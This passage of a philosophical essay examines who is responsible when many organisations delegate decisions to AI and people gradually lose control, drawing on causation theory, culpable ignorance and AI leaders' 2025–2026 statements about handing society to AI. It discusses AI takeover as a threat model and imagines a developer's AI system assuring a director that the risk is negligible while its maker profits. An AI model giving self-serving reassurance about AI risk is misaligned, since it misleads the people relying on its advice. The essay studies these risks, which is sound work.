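A citizen whose bank and hospital have both delegated their main decisions to AI would achieve very little by changing banks. Young likewise accepts that a single shopper can't change working conditions by refusing to buy. She would have the citizen try to persuade others that what is happening is an injustice rather than bad luck. McKeown's *Individuals as Agents of Justice* develops Young's argument into a responsibility to take part in global civil society.

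For most people this duty would be fairly modest. The citizen could join a patients' group, ask her representative why nobody is counting, and consider the answer when she votes. If she already spends her free evenings campaigning for affordable housing, she has a good reason to do less about AI. Founding a national movement would be admirable, but it seems too much to require of her, because her connection to the problem is slight and she has no special ability to found one.

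An engineer at the developer knows things the citizen can't find out, such as how customers use the system and how often they still check its decisions. This gives her a stronger duty to act than the citizen has, even if she has done nothing wrong. Suppose she is the engineer who asked for a study before the launch and was told there was no time. Her protest may clear her of blame, but she can still do something about the danger. She could look for colleagues who share her concern, because a manager can ignore one engineer more easily than forty. She could also help a professional body write a test of whether an organisation's staff can still work without the system. Resigning might make her less useful, since she would lose access to inside information and to her colleagues.

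The minister who oversees the regulator is in a different position, because all three of van de Poel and Sand's considerations apply. The danger is serious, few other people can propose a law, and the matter falls within the minister's authority. The regulator may legally review only one sale at a time, but this does not excuse the minister. A minister who lacks the power to limit the total ought to ask the legislature for it.

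Even a minister with that power couldn't guarantee success, but the duty requires only a process that would normally work. For instance, every buyer might have to report to the regulator, which would pause sales once they reached a cautious limit, until it had tested whether people could take back control of their decisions. The minister would also have to check that the reports were coming in and that the tests were done honestly.

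A minister may fear that such limits will only drive business abroad. Other governments probably have the same fear, and they have no shared procedure for deciding how much delegation to allow. In that respect ministers are like the hundred directors, and each minister has a reason to call the others before the business moves.

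## Whether a contribution counts if the outcome would have happened anyway

A director who never called the others can later say, correctly, that her own decision changed nothing. Ninety organisations delegated, and 60 were enough for people to lose control, so they would have lost it even if her organisation had refused. Each of the other 89 directors can correctly say the same.

Courts often ask whether a harm would have happened "but for" what the defendant did. This test works well when one person pushes another down the stairs, but in the delegation case none of the ninety organisations counts as a cause. If exactly 60 had delegated, any of them could have preserved human control by refusing, so each would count as a cause of the loss, but none would if a 61st had also delegated. A director who feared a lawsuit could therefore protect herself and 59 others by persuading one more organisation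 to delegate.

### A necessary part of a sufficient set

Braham and van Hees use a different test, the NESS test, which grew out of Hart and Honoré's work on causation in the law. Under this test, an act is a cause if it is a necessary element of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. Any delegating hospital's decision, together with those of 59 others that delegated, was enough to end human control, and the 59 without it were not. Each of the ninety decisions to delegate was therefore a cause. The ten refusals were not causes, because a refusal is never necessary to make a set sufficient for the loss of control.

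The set can also include omissions, such as the legislature's failure to restrict delegation.

All this assumes that the ninety contracts took effect at about the same time. If they took effect one by one over ten years, people lost control with the sixtieth, and the last thirty came too late to cause the loss, though they may have made it harder to reverse. The arithmetic below assumes that all the organisations decide at once.

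It takes little to be a cause in this sense. Millions of customers paid for the services that made delegation profitable, and some of them may count as causes. Katz argues that a purchase can contribute causally to a wrong even when far more people buy than the wrong requires, but then has to ask how much such a small contribution matters.

### Three boats on a lake

In *Joint Responsibility without Individual Control*, Björnsson (2010) describes three people, Alice, Bill and Cecil, who each keep a small boat on the same lake. One spring they paint their boats and pour the leftover solvent into the water. None of them knows about the others. They all vaguely know that solvent could harm wildlife, but disposing of it safely would be a hassle. Solvent from any two of them is enough to wipe out the fish, and the fish die.

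None of the three made a difference, yet nearly everyone Björnsson asked thought all three were responsible for the dead fish, not just for being reckless. The NESS test fits this reaction, since Alice's and Bill's solvent together was enough to kill the fish and neither's was enough alone. But Björnsson doubts that the test explains it, because the test gives the wrong answer when he changes the story.

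In one variation, Adam is the only polluter, but mud at the bottom of the lake produces just enough of the same poison to kill the fish by itself. Adam's solvent and part of the mud's poison together form a sufficient set, so he passes the NESS test. Most people are still reluctant to hold him responsible for the fish dying, although he did exactly what Alice did. In another variation, Alice builds a device that will empty her bucket into the lake only if the others don't pour in enough. The others pour in enough, so the device never runs. Her device and Bill's solvent would have guaranteed the outcome, so the test seems to count her as a cause even though her solvent never touched the water.

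Björnsson proposes that we hold people jointly responsible when their motives explain the outcome in a normal way. The fish died because Alice, Bill and Cecil didn't care enough about the lake. In Adam's case, the mud is the better explanation.

This would separate some of the ninety organisations from others. Most of them may well have signed because they didn't care enough whether people could take the decisions back, but that explanation doesn't fit the hospital director well, since she worried about this and delegated because her patients would get better care.

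The proposal has a drawback when applied to gradual disempowerment, though. Björnsson notes that everyday explanations are selective. When lightning burns down a house, we mention the lightning and not the oxygen, because we expect oxygen to be there. People also expect companies to pursue profit, so they may treat ninety profitable decisions as background and blame the regulator, who was supposed to do something unusual. In later work, Björnsson requires only that a normal explanation of the outcome involve the person's substandard will, but we still have to decide what standard of concern we may expect of a company.

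### What kind of control blame requires

None of the directors controlled the outcome, so perhaps none of them is to blame. Van de Poel and Sand examine this argument using Fischer and Ravizza's distinction between regulative and guidance control. A person with regulative control could have acted otherwise or brought about a different result. Guidance control requires only that the act came from the person's own capacity to respond to reasons. Suppose a director gladly signs the contract, unaware that the owner would have replaced her that afternoon if she had refused. She could not have kept the company from delegating, but she had guidance control over signing.

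Fischer and Ravizza add a requirement for outcomes that also depend on what happens after she signs, such as the loss of human control. Roughly, she is responsible only if acting differently would have changed the outcome, holding fixed what everyone else did. This is close to the but-for test, and under it none of the three boat owners or the ninety organisations would be responsible.

Van de Poel and Sand think this verdict about the lake is wrong. They suggest a weaker requirement, that the person's act would have decided the outcome in at least one possible situation. Alice meets it because her solvent would have been decisive if Bill had been the only other person to pour his. Each organisation also meets it, because its choice would have been decisive if exactly 59 others had delegated.

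They admit that this requirement may be too weak. Every driver on earth would then control the climate, since we can imagine a situation in which her trip takes emissions past a threshold. They suggest that the driver may differ from the boat owners in some other condition of blame, such as wrongdoing. One could also strengthen the requirement by asking how likely it was that the act would matter.

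### The chance of being decisive

Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that a tiny chance of deciding an election can be a good reason to vote, because so much depends on the result. Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) applies similar reasoning to harm. His main example is a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25. Most purchases have no effect on the order, but every twenty-fifth one causes the butcher to order another crate. A customer who doesn't know how many chickens have sold since the last order has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more to suffer. On average, that is one chicken per purchase, the same as if the butcher ordered them one at a time.

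In the delegation case, an organisation's decision is decisive only if exactly 59 of the other 99 delegate. If the organisation regards every number from 0 to 99 as equally likely, its chance of being decisive is 1 in 100. If instead each of the others delegates independently with probability 0.9, the chance is the number of ways to choose 59 organisations out of 99 (about 8 × 10²⁷), multiplied by 0.9⁵⁹ and by 0.1⁴⁰, which is about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵.

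To compare these chances with what an organisation gains, we need to put a price on the loss of human control. Any figure is artificial, but let's say 1,000 trillion dollars, which is several years of world output.

| What the organisation expects of the other 99 | Chance of being decisive | Expected harm from delegating |
|---|---|---|
| Every number from 0 to 99 is equally likely | 1 in 100 | 10 trillion dollars |
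| Each delegates with probability 0.7 | About 1 in 140 | 7.3 trillion dollars |
| Each delegates with probability 0.8 | About 1 in 580,000 | 1.7 billion dollars |
| Each delegates with probability 0.9 | About 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ | Less than 2 dollars |

If delegating saves the organisation 50 million dollars, it should refuse in the first three rows and delegate in the last. This result is uncomfortable because the surer an organisation is that everyone else will do the harmful thing, the less reason it has to hold back. If all of them assume the last row applies, they will all delegate, and human control will be lost in exchange for each organisation saving 50 million dollars.

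However, few directors could be as confident as the last row requires. An organisation that was 99% sure of the last row and gave the first row a 1% chance would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being decisive, and an expected harm of 100 billion dollars. The last row also assumes that organisations decide independently, but companies watch one another, so a few prominent refusals might lead to many more.

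Most importantly, the calculation uses the number 60, which nobody in the case knew. Suppose an organisation thought the threshold was equally likely to be any number from 1 to 100. Then it would have a 1 in 100 chance of being decisive whatever the others did, because exactly one of those thresholds is one more than the number of others that delegate. So a director who pleads ignorance of the threshold weakens her claim that refusing was pointless.

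### Objections to the calculation

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, objects that people usually know more than Kagan assumes. He imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and sells between 14,000 and 16,000. Richard will print 5,000 more next month only if he sells over 18,000. Anyone who knows these figures can see that a single sale has practically no chance of causing the extra printing, so it would be a mistake to reason that each sale has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing 5,000 more shirts, and so causes one shirt on average. Budolfson thinks real supply chains have similar but smaller buffers, and that how far we expect to be from the tipping point matters most.

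He is right about the mathematics, as the last row of the table shows. But his objection is much stronger for chickens than for AI, because farmers and supermarkets have decades of sales records, while nobody has a record of societies that delegated too much to AI.

*When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) gives another reply. It argues that the best reasons for thinking one person shouldn't bother are equally reasons for thinking a group of like-minded people shouldn't. In the delegation case, 31 more refusals would have saved human control. If only a dozen organisations had been willing to refuse, their joint refusal would have been as futile as a single one. Fifty willing organisations could have succeeded together, but each would have needed to know about the others. A director who thinks refusing alone is pointless therefore has a reason to find out who else is willing.

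Nefsky's *Climate Change and Individual Obligations* reports another argument by Budolfson, about timing. If one driver's trip takes emissions past a threshold, someone else's would have done so an instant later, so staying at home achieves nothing. For organisations, the delay might be long enough to matter. If ninety of them sign over ten years, they sign about forty days apart on average. If one of the first sixty refused, the loss would come roughly forty days later, which might give a legislature time to hold a vote.

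Nefsky's own objection is that the calculation can't be used to distinguish between people who seem very different. Ms. Lavish often flies away for weekends, heats an indoor pool and drives her SUV along a scenic highway most Sundays for fun. Ms. Green lives in a tiny flat without air conditioning and occasionally drives her grandmother's old car to the woods to hike. If one of Green's trips produces the same emissions as one of Lavish's and gives as much pleasure, the calculation implies that both trips are wrong or neither is. Nefsky thinks Lavish is acting wrongly and Green isn't, and concludes that we need an "imperfect" view, roughly one on which people have a duty but some choice about when and how to fulfil it.

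This is a more serious problem for citizens, and for real companies that hand over hundreds of small decisions, than for the hundred organisations, which each make one large decision. A charity that automates its payroll after keeping its human staff for years seems different from a bank that automates its last department, even if both steps carry the same risk.

Some losses may also involve no threshold. Kagan discusses a torture machine with a thousand switches, each of which raises the current too little for the victim to feel. If human influence declines in this way, each organisation may take away too little for anyone to notice. But unlike pain, influence can shrink without anyone feeling it. An organisation that removes a hundredth of people's influence has therefore made a difference, and even the but-for test would count it as the cause of that loss.

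Calculating expected harm also doesn't establish blame for the harm itself. Galvin and Harris (2014), in *Individual Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Climate Change*, object that "risking a bad outcome is not the same as producing" one. If an organisation takes a 1 in 100 risk of being decisive and turns out not to be, we can criticise it for taking the risk, but the calculation gives us no grounds for blaming it for the loss. Kagan's argument is therefore more useful to a director deciding what to do than to an investigator assigning blame afterwards.

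Nefsky's view can give an organisation a reason to refuse that doesn't depend on the odds. In *Featured Philosop-her* (2016), she summarises her view that an act can help without making a difference, as long as it makes progress and isn't superfluous. Keeping human control takes 41 refusals. While the result is still open, an organisation that refuses could be one of them, much as a person who carries one bucket to a fire helps to put it out. After 60 have delegated, another refusal is superfluous. But someone who is certain that the fire will go out, or that it won't, whatever she does may reasonably ask why she should carry the bucket. This worry is reflected in the title of a paper about Nefsky's view, *What Is the Point of Helping?*

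### Whether there was a safer option

For Braham and van Hees, an organisation that caused the loss is responsible for it only if it also meets the avoidance condition, which requires that it had a reasonable alternative with a lower chance of making it a cause in the NESS sense. The alternative need not have been likely to prevent the loss.

An organisation can be a cause of the loss only if it delegates, and it becomes one whenever at least 59 others delegate too. The chance of that is 41% if every number of other delegators is equally likely, and almost 100% if each of the others delegates with probability 0.9. So an organisation that is confident the others will delegate can be practically certain that delegating would make it a cause of the loss. That confidence counts against it here, although it made delegation look harmless in the table.

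On this view, each of the ninety is responsible if refusing was reasonable, though compulsion might still excuse some of them. The two friends who missed each other are not responsible, because neither had a safer option.

The condition is also needed because too many people would be responsible under the NESS test alone. Braham and van Hees illustrate this with the US presidential election of 2000, when Bush narrowly won Florida although Gore and Nader together had more votes there. Under the NESS test, even Gore's voters were a cause of Bush's victory, because they could have joined Nader's voters and elected Nader. But voting for Gore was their best chance of not contributing to a Bush victory, so they are not responsible for it. Nader's voters are responsible, because they could have voted for Gore. Most of them strongly disliked Bush's politics, which shows that people can be responsible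 for a result they opposed.

### Why no procedure shares responsibility perfectly

Braham and van Hees's theorem shows that, unless one person can dictate the result, no decision procedure can rule out both responsibility voids, where nobody is responsible, and fragmented responsibility, where the people responsible answer for different things.

They illustrate fragmentation with a department choosing between Alice and Ben, who study voting theory, and Charlie, who studies economic statistics. The vote is tied, and the chair breaks the tie by voting for Ben. The member who voted for Alice is responsible for the department's hiring a voting theorist, because a vote for Charlie would have made that less likely, but not for its hiring a man. The member who voted for Charlie is responsible for its hiring a man, but not for its hiring a voting theorist. Only the chair is responsible for both.

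The proof starts by assuming that a procedure allows neither voids nor fragmentation. Then anyone who is responsible for one feature of the result is responsible for all of them. Someone who did everything possible for Alice can't be responsible for her losing, so if she loses, they are responsible for nothing. Now suppose the committee is divided into three camps, one doing all it can for Alice, one for Ben and one for Charlie. If a fourth candidate won, nobody would be responsible, which would be a void. So one camp's candidate must win, and Braham and van Hees show that a camp that succeeds against such opposition can always succeed.

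Next, take the smallest group that can always secure Alice's win, and suppose it has more than one member. One member switches to Ben, the rest still back Alice, and everyone outside the group backs Charlie. Charlie can't win, because then the outsiders could always secure his win, which contradicts the group's power to secure Alice's. Alice can't win either, because then a smaller group would have been enough. So Ben wins, and the member who switched can always secure his win without help. A similar step shows that this member can do the same for Alice, so the group wasn't the smallest. For every candidate, then, there is one person who can always secure that candidate's win. It has to be the same person each time, because two people with this power could use it for different candidates at once.

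The theorem assumes at least three possible outcomes, that every alternative is reasonable, and that only individuals bear responsibility. It shows only that at least one combination of choices, possibly an unlikely one, leads to a void or to fragmentation.

If we treat each organisation as an individual and ask only whether people kept or lost control, there are two outcomes, and the theorem doesn't apply. The simple delegation case has neither problem, because everyone who delegated is responsible if people lose control, and everyone who refused is responsible if they keep it.

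This result disappears once we describe the outcome in more detail. Suppose the colleges that train human staff also close if 95 or more organisations delegate. If only 90 delegate, people lose control but the colleges survive. The 90 are responsible for the loss of control, and the ten that refused are responsible for the colleges' survival. This fragmented responsibility seems harmless here, and even fair.

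Fragmentation makes it harder for investigators to decide who owes more. Braham and van Hees accept it in order to avoid responsibility voids, but they warn that people will dispute which features of the outcome matter most. A government could avoid such disputes by letting one official make all hundred decisions, but most people would think that a much worse way to lose influence.

### "If I don't, someone else will"

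People who say that someone else would take their place are making a causal claim, and usually also a moral one, that they therefore do nothing wrong. Thompson mostly rejected this excuse, but the causal claim is worth checking separately.

In the case of the hundred organisations, no other organisation delegates in place of one that refuses, so the count falls from 90 to 89. The director can truthfully say that enough others had already delegated, but not that another would have stepped in. Replacement is more likely inside an organisation, where a board can dismiss a reluctant director, or among sellers. Suppose an AI developer holds back its system, and there is an 80% chance that a rival will sell a similar one a year later. Holding back still leaves a 20% chance that the rival doesn't sell one, and otherwise gives the regulator a year in which it could start counting. The rival may be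 telling its own staff that the developer will sell anyway.

Suppose the causal claim is true, and a replacement would sign the same contract the same day. If only differences in outcome matter, the director may as well sign. Under Braham and van Hees's conditions, her signature still matters, because she could have avoided contributing, even though her company could not. Like Alice with her unused device, the replacement who never had to sign is not responsible for the loss. If the replacement's availability also excused the director, neither of them would be responsible.

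Placani (2024), in *Individual Responsibility for Collective Climate Change Harms*, supports this answer with an example. Ten strangers in a subway car are holding on to straps, unaware that their combined weight is tightening a rope around an innocent person's neck. No single strap makes a noticeable difference. Once they realise this, each should let go, and Placani thinks the same would be true of a billion passengers.

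The strap example is persuasive partly because letting go requires almost no sacrifice. Placani's duty covers only harm that people can reasonably avoid, so a director who would have to give up a great deal to avoid it may still have an excuse. The fact that she is replaceable seems to reduce what we can demand of her, because her sacrifice would achieve so little, but it doesn't seem to make her act innocent.

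### What evidence would settle the matter

Much of this dispute is about facts an investigator could look for. Contract dates would show which organisations signed before the sixtieth. Board minutes and forecasts would show how many others each organisation expected to delegate, and how sure it was. A board that expected "somewhere between 40 and 80" others to delegate can't rely on the last row of the table.

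The ten organisations that refused would be especially informative. If their customers stayed, refusing was a more reasonable alternative than the others claimed. If their customers left for organisations that had delegated, the same decisions may have passed to AI anyway. One could also check whether competitors delayed their own decisions after a well-known organisation refused, and whether a rival developer really had a similar system ready to sell. Having staff regularly try to work without AI for a week would give some idea of where the threshold lies while people can still stay below it.

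None of this would settle whether someone can be to blame for an outcome without having made a difference to it. Two people could agree on the facts about every contract and every customer and still disagree about whether Alice is to blame. Björnsson's evidence that people hold her responsible is the reaction of those he happened to ask. Larger surveys could test whether most people share that reaction, and whether they still do with ninety or ninety million boats instead of three, but they would not show whether those people are right.

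## Whether the people involved knew enough to be blamed

Alice, Bill and Cecil vaguely knew that solvent could harm wildlife. If their cans had been labelled "safe for fish", most people would blame them much less, even though the fish would still have died. Everyone in the delegation case could offer a similar excuse, because nobody knew that people would lose control once 60 organisations had delegated.

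A director who signs a contract handing decisions to AI and later says "I didn't know" could mean three things. She may not have known that handing decisions to AI could lead people to lose control of their institutions (ignorance of the danger). She may have known this but not realised that her own contract added to the danger (ignorance of her contribution). Or she may have known both but not how many more such contracts it would take for people to lose control (ignorance of the threshold).

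### When not knowing is a fault

*Is Ignorance of Climate Change Culpable?* (Robichaud, 2016) compares three men who each build a house and choose cheap, inefficient construction. Strat suspects that climate change might be serious but avoids asking his neighbour, a climate scientist, because she might convince him to spend more. Tex follows the subject avidly, but only through news sources that his family has trusted for generations, and he has learned from them to distrust climate scientists. Norm could easily learn about climate change, but it never occurs to him to look into it.

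Philosophers call ignorance culpable when it is the person's own fault, and culpable ignorance doesn't excuse what the person does. One test is whether a reasonable person would have known better. Steven Vanderheiden used this test to argue that after three major international reports on climate change, nobody could reasonably plead ignorance. Robichaud replies that scientists agree about many things that sensible people have never heard of. It is also unclear whether we should judge Tex by what anyone ought to believe or by what we could expect of someone with his upbringing.

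Michael Zimmerman, Gideon Rosen and Neil Levy defend a stricter view, volitionism. They accept that people have duties to check things, such as the expiry date on a medicine. But someone who fails to check may not have realised that she ought to. Whether she is to blame then depends on whether she neglected an earlier duty that would have made her realise it, and the same question arises about that duty, and so on. Volitionists think this regress stops only where someone knowingly failed to do what they believed they should. They therefore excuse Norm and Tex, and blame Strat only if he believed he ought to ask his neighbour. On this view, very few people are to blame for not knowing about climate change.

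Nomy Arpaly and others ask instead whether the ignorance shows a lack of concern for what matters morally. Strat's clearly does, but whether Norm's does depends on why he is ignorant. If he modestly assumes that big problems are beyond him, he may have made an honest mistake, but if he is so self-centred that he would ignore the evidence even if someone showed it to him, he is to blame.

Volitionism seems too lenient towards people with power. It would excuse a director who has never wondered about side effects but blame a more conscientious one who wondered and then put off asking. However, someone whose job includes a duty to stay informed can fail knowingly, as volitionists require for blame. In Robichaud's example, taken from Daniel Fouke, a physician knows that a study has found dangers in a popular drug and that she should read it, but chooses not to. Fouke calls such a choice a "benighting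 act". Similarly, anyone who becomes a drug inspector has accepted a duty to keep up with the evidence, so he can hardly say later that it never occurred to him to look.

### What AI leaders have acknowledged

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the signatories. These three can't claim they never considered that AI might be catastrophic. But the statement doesn't describe how a catastrophe would happen. A signatory could have been thinking of an engineered virus and never have considered that hospitals buying software that works might contribute to one. A hospital director who read about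 the statement in a newspaper had even less reason to connect it with her hospital's purchases.

Anyone who read Kulveit and colleagues' 2025 paper learned that gradual disempowerment might be a danger and how ordinary purchases could add to it. Most people didn't read the paper. We can expect an AI developer's safety researchers to have heard of it within months, but a hospital director could miss it for years without being at fault.

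In July of the same year, Altman gave a similar warning to bankers and regulators. According to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025), an audience member asked what kept him up at night. One of his three answers was that AI models could "kind of accidentally take over the world" because people would rely on systems they couldn't understand, "even without a drop of malevolence from anyone". He imagined a president who could do no better than follow the advice of a future ChatGPT, and he imagined handing OpenAI over to it himself. He added that this "might be the right decision in any individual case", but that society would have moved much of its decision-making to the system.

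This is very close to the delegation case. After that talk, Altman could not claim to be unaware of the danger or of how separate decisions add up to it. The bankers and regulators in the room, if they were listening, could hardly claim this either.

Another warning from 2025 reached far more people. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) report in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that tens of thousands of people signed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and strong public support. A legislator who knew of this call could no longer say that nobody was worried. But the call was about building AI far more capable than people, so a bank's managers might reasonably think it didn't apply to buying software to choose the bank's suppliers.

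By November 2026, AI leaders were arguing publicly about whether people should ever deliberately hand over control. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. She also cited Amodei's remark that society would want to turn over "life-critical" decisions to AI, but he had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that we shouldn't accept a "handover" of society to AI. Altman also spoke up for human agency.

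Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he said AI should remain subject to democratic processes and accused unnamed rivals of using phrases like "human control and agency" without substantially changing what they build. He also distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug.

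Wang, Altman and Amodei all described a loss of human control in order to reject it, so none of them can plead ignorance of the danger. They might still fail to see their own contribution to it. In the delegation case, people lose control because organisations hand over tasks such as hiring and buying, so a company whose products only complete tasks can still add to the danger. A developer who relied on Amodei's distinction between completing tasks and governing could sincerely overlook this, believing that people lose control only by letting AI govern. Amodei doesn't seem to overlook it entirely, since he said that companies may need to slow or stop deployment where it threatens severe job disruption. Whether developers see their own contribution is also a question for Meta and OpenAI, whose products automate work too.

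The employees who favour a handover have a different defence. They expect people to give up authority and think this would often be good. Robichaud distinguishes ignorance of facts from ignorance of what is right, and concentrates on the first because the second raises further complications. If these employees are wrong, their mistake is moral, and a document showing that they foresaw the outcome would not surprise them.

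Others foresee the outcome and don't want it. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an unnamed person who builds AI at a large company. He said permanent human disempowerment was not his "preferred outcome", but he could see no other option after superintelligence, which he thought nobody could now stop. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks most AI companies and leaders know a handover is deeply unwanted but have no better plan. People in this position can't plead ignorance of the danger. They would have to say they had no choice, which is harder to defend for someone who could resign.

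Far more people can still plead ignorance of the danger, including most customers and probably many directors outside the technology industry. That is becoming harder for politicians to do. Mills notes that Governor Wes Moore of Maryland discussed the question in an interview that same week.

### When experts disagree

A director could reply that she heard reassurances as well as warnings. Earlier in the same talk, Altman told the bankers that "no one knows what happens next" and that AI would probably resemble most earlier technologies, with people using better tools to do more. A banker could have believed this reassurance. In October 2026 Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, criticised what he calls a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will inevitably take over from people. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus”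 That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he argued that people who held this view five or ten years ago would have predicted far more joblessness and disempowerment by now. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi reject the prospect of institutions without people altogether in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*.

Surveys of specialists don't settle the matter either. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents at top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Most respondents therefore put the chance below 10%. The question also covered any route to disaster, just as the Delphi study's estimates covered much more than gradual disempowerment.

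A director who considered all this in good faith could reasonably conclude that a loss of control was unlikely, but not that it was impossible. If one specialist puts the chance at 10% and another at zero, a person who can't tell which is right shouldn't simply assume the chance is zero. How she found her expert also matters. If she consulted four and kept the one who approved of the contract, she is behaving like Strat.

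She might also say that a warning of a possible harm didn't give her knowledge of it. This is true, but suspicion can be enough for blame. Strat didn't know that climate change was dangerous, but he avoided his neighbour because he knew it might be. For the same reason, ignorance of the threshold is a weak excuse for anyone who suspected that there was one. A driver on a cliff road in fog ought to slow down because he doesn't know where the edge is. The third organisation to delegate has a better excuse than the fifty-eighth, since it could reasonably assume that any threshold was a long way off.

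The remaining difficulty is how likely a harm must seem before it is wrong to go ahead. Suppose, as before, that delegating saves an organisation 50 million dollars and that losing human control is as bad as losing 1,000 trillion dollars. The director thinks there is a probability *p* that a threshold exists, and that the threshold, if there is one, is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 100. Her chance of being decisive is then *p*/100, and the expected harm is *p* × 10 trillion dollars. This exceeds the saving if *p* is above 1 in 200,000.

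Such a low bar would forbid almost any new technology, because someone can nearly always imagine a disaster with those odds. Refusing also has remote dangers, and a hospital that refuses may lose patients the system would have saved. So we should require some evidence of the danger, and count the benefits to other people as well as the organisation's savings.

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who want governments to halt the development of superintelligence, point out that the nuclear industry, for example, takes strict precautions against risks that are hundreds of times less likely than a 10% chance of extinction and would kill far fewer people. They also cite Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation. Neither figure is about gradual disempowerment. But a director who believed that mass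 delegation had even a 1% chance of permanently ending human control would find it hard to justify going ahead to reduce administrative costs.

Requiring an easy precaution takes much weaker evidence than requiring a drastic one. Withdrawing a system that helps patients requires strong evidence, whereas finding out how many other hospitals use it might take an afternoon. Many of the most likely faults in the delegation case are failures to take easy precautions like this, where someone could have asked but didn't.

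An AI developer's decision to continue despite warnings is poor evidence that its leaders didn't believe them. Tan's model of a race between two developers gives one reason. Only the winner gets the prize, but a disaster caused by either developer ruins both. Waiting doesn't protect a developer from its rival's disaster, so the harm from ruin counts equally against waiting and continuing, and doesn't affect the choice. Both developers then go ahead even when they expect the result to be bad. Tan assumes that the race has already started and that coming second is worth almost nothing, which fits AI developers better than hospitals. Tan contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which developers who can still choose whether to race may cooperate if the danger is large enough.

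### Relying on AI for advice about AI

Suppose a director asks the developer's own system whether delegating could be dangerous in the long run. It answers that the risk is negligible, and she approves the delegation.

We usually excuse people who follow a competent adviser, such as a patient who takes what the doctor prescribes. But the adviser should have a good record on the kind of question at hand, and preferably no stake in the answer. The system may have chosen suppliers very well for years, but nobody can have tested its predictions about a society that delegates most of its decisions, and the company that trained it profits if she signs. She therefore had good reason to ask someone else as well.

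Villegas-Galaviz and Martin (2023), in *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care*, argue that when a firm defers to AI as an authority, its managers see less of how their decisions affect people, but the firm remains responsible for those decisions. They add that people more easily discount harms far in the future. This may explain why the director didn't worry, but it doesn't excuse her if she could still have looked into the effects of her decisions.

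A director has a better excuse if nobody was left to ask. Altman told the bankers that some young people say they can't make any decision without telling ChatGPT everything that is going on. One of them might become a director at a company whose last human analysts left before she arrived. She would be in much the same position as Tex, because she would get the same answer from every source she trusts. An investigator applying Fouke's idea of a benighting act would look to the person who dismissed the analysts. That person is to blame if they realised that the company would no longer be able to check its software's advice.

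Over a long enough period, dependence on AI could leave nobody knowing enough to be blamed. At the start, people can assess the evidence of danger for themselves but have little of it. Later there may be plenty of evidence, but few people who can assess it without AI. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that within five to twenty years nobody will still understand finance, politics or science. People who had both the warnings and the ability to assess them would have the weakest excuse, and in 2026 that group probably includes many executives and officials.

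### What four people in the delegation case could have known

Suppose the organisations sign one after another, and one of them is a bank that signs fifty-eighth.

| | The danger | Their own contribution | The threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Knew of it, because an engineer asked for a study | Knew how many systems it had sold | Didn't know, and cancelled the study that might have helped |
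| The bank | Had probably seen it in the news | Could have learned from the trade press how many others had signed | Didn't know |
| The regulator | Should have known, because of its job | Could have added up its own approvals | Didn't know |
| A citizen | Had perhaps heard of it | Probably never thought about it | Didn't know |

The developer's sales staff knew that 57 organisations had bought the system, and its engineers suspected that people would find it hard to take decisions back, but perhaps nobody was aware of both. If so, each employee could plead partial ignorance. The developer as an organisation has a weaker excuse, because it could have had the two groups share what they knew. The manager who turned down the study has the weakest excuse.

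The bank's best argument is that 57 organisations had already delegated and nothing had gone wrong. If the harm grew steadily with each contract, this would be good evidence that one more was safe. If the harm starts only past a threshold, it shows only that the threshold was higher than 57. Many sensible people would miss this, so the bank's mistake seems forgivable if it was honest. It is less forgivable if the bank employs risk managers who make the same distinction every day when they lend money.

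The regulator resembles Fouke's physician, except that the unread study was in its own files. If the law prevented it from considering the total, it could at least have reported the total to the minister. An official who assumed that another department was counting has some excuse if he had reason to think so.

The citizen is like Norm. Volitionists would excuse her, and on Arpaly's view she is probably blameless too, if she simply assumed that the experts were dealing with it. If she had been curious, she could have found out how many organisations had delegated by reading the trade press, as the bank could, but it would be unreasonable to expect most customers to read it.

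### What evidence would show who knew

Public statements reveal less about a person's beliefs than they seem to, and readers of the same interviews can disagree about what those beliefs are. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei's denial didn't address his earlier remarks. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, still infers from Amodei's writing and other Anthropic leaders' statements that Amodei supports a handover.

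Lawsuits can bring out internal documents. Mills mentions an old product slide, made public in litigation, that described Anthropic's vision of a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". A slide like this shows that someone at the company had thought about such a future, but an investigator would also need to know who wrote it, whether it was a joke, and who took it seriously. People who were there could answer these questions, as could the builder Teslo quotes, if he were willing to give his name.

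In the delegation case, the useful records would include the engineer's request for a study and the manager's reply, the bank's risk assessment, and any note in which an official suggested counting the approvals. Records of what directors asked their AI systems could be especially revealing. If the bank's director asked about long-term dangers and the system warned her, she can't say she didn't know about them. If she rephrased the question until she got a reassuring answer, she is in Strat's position.

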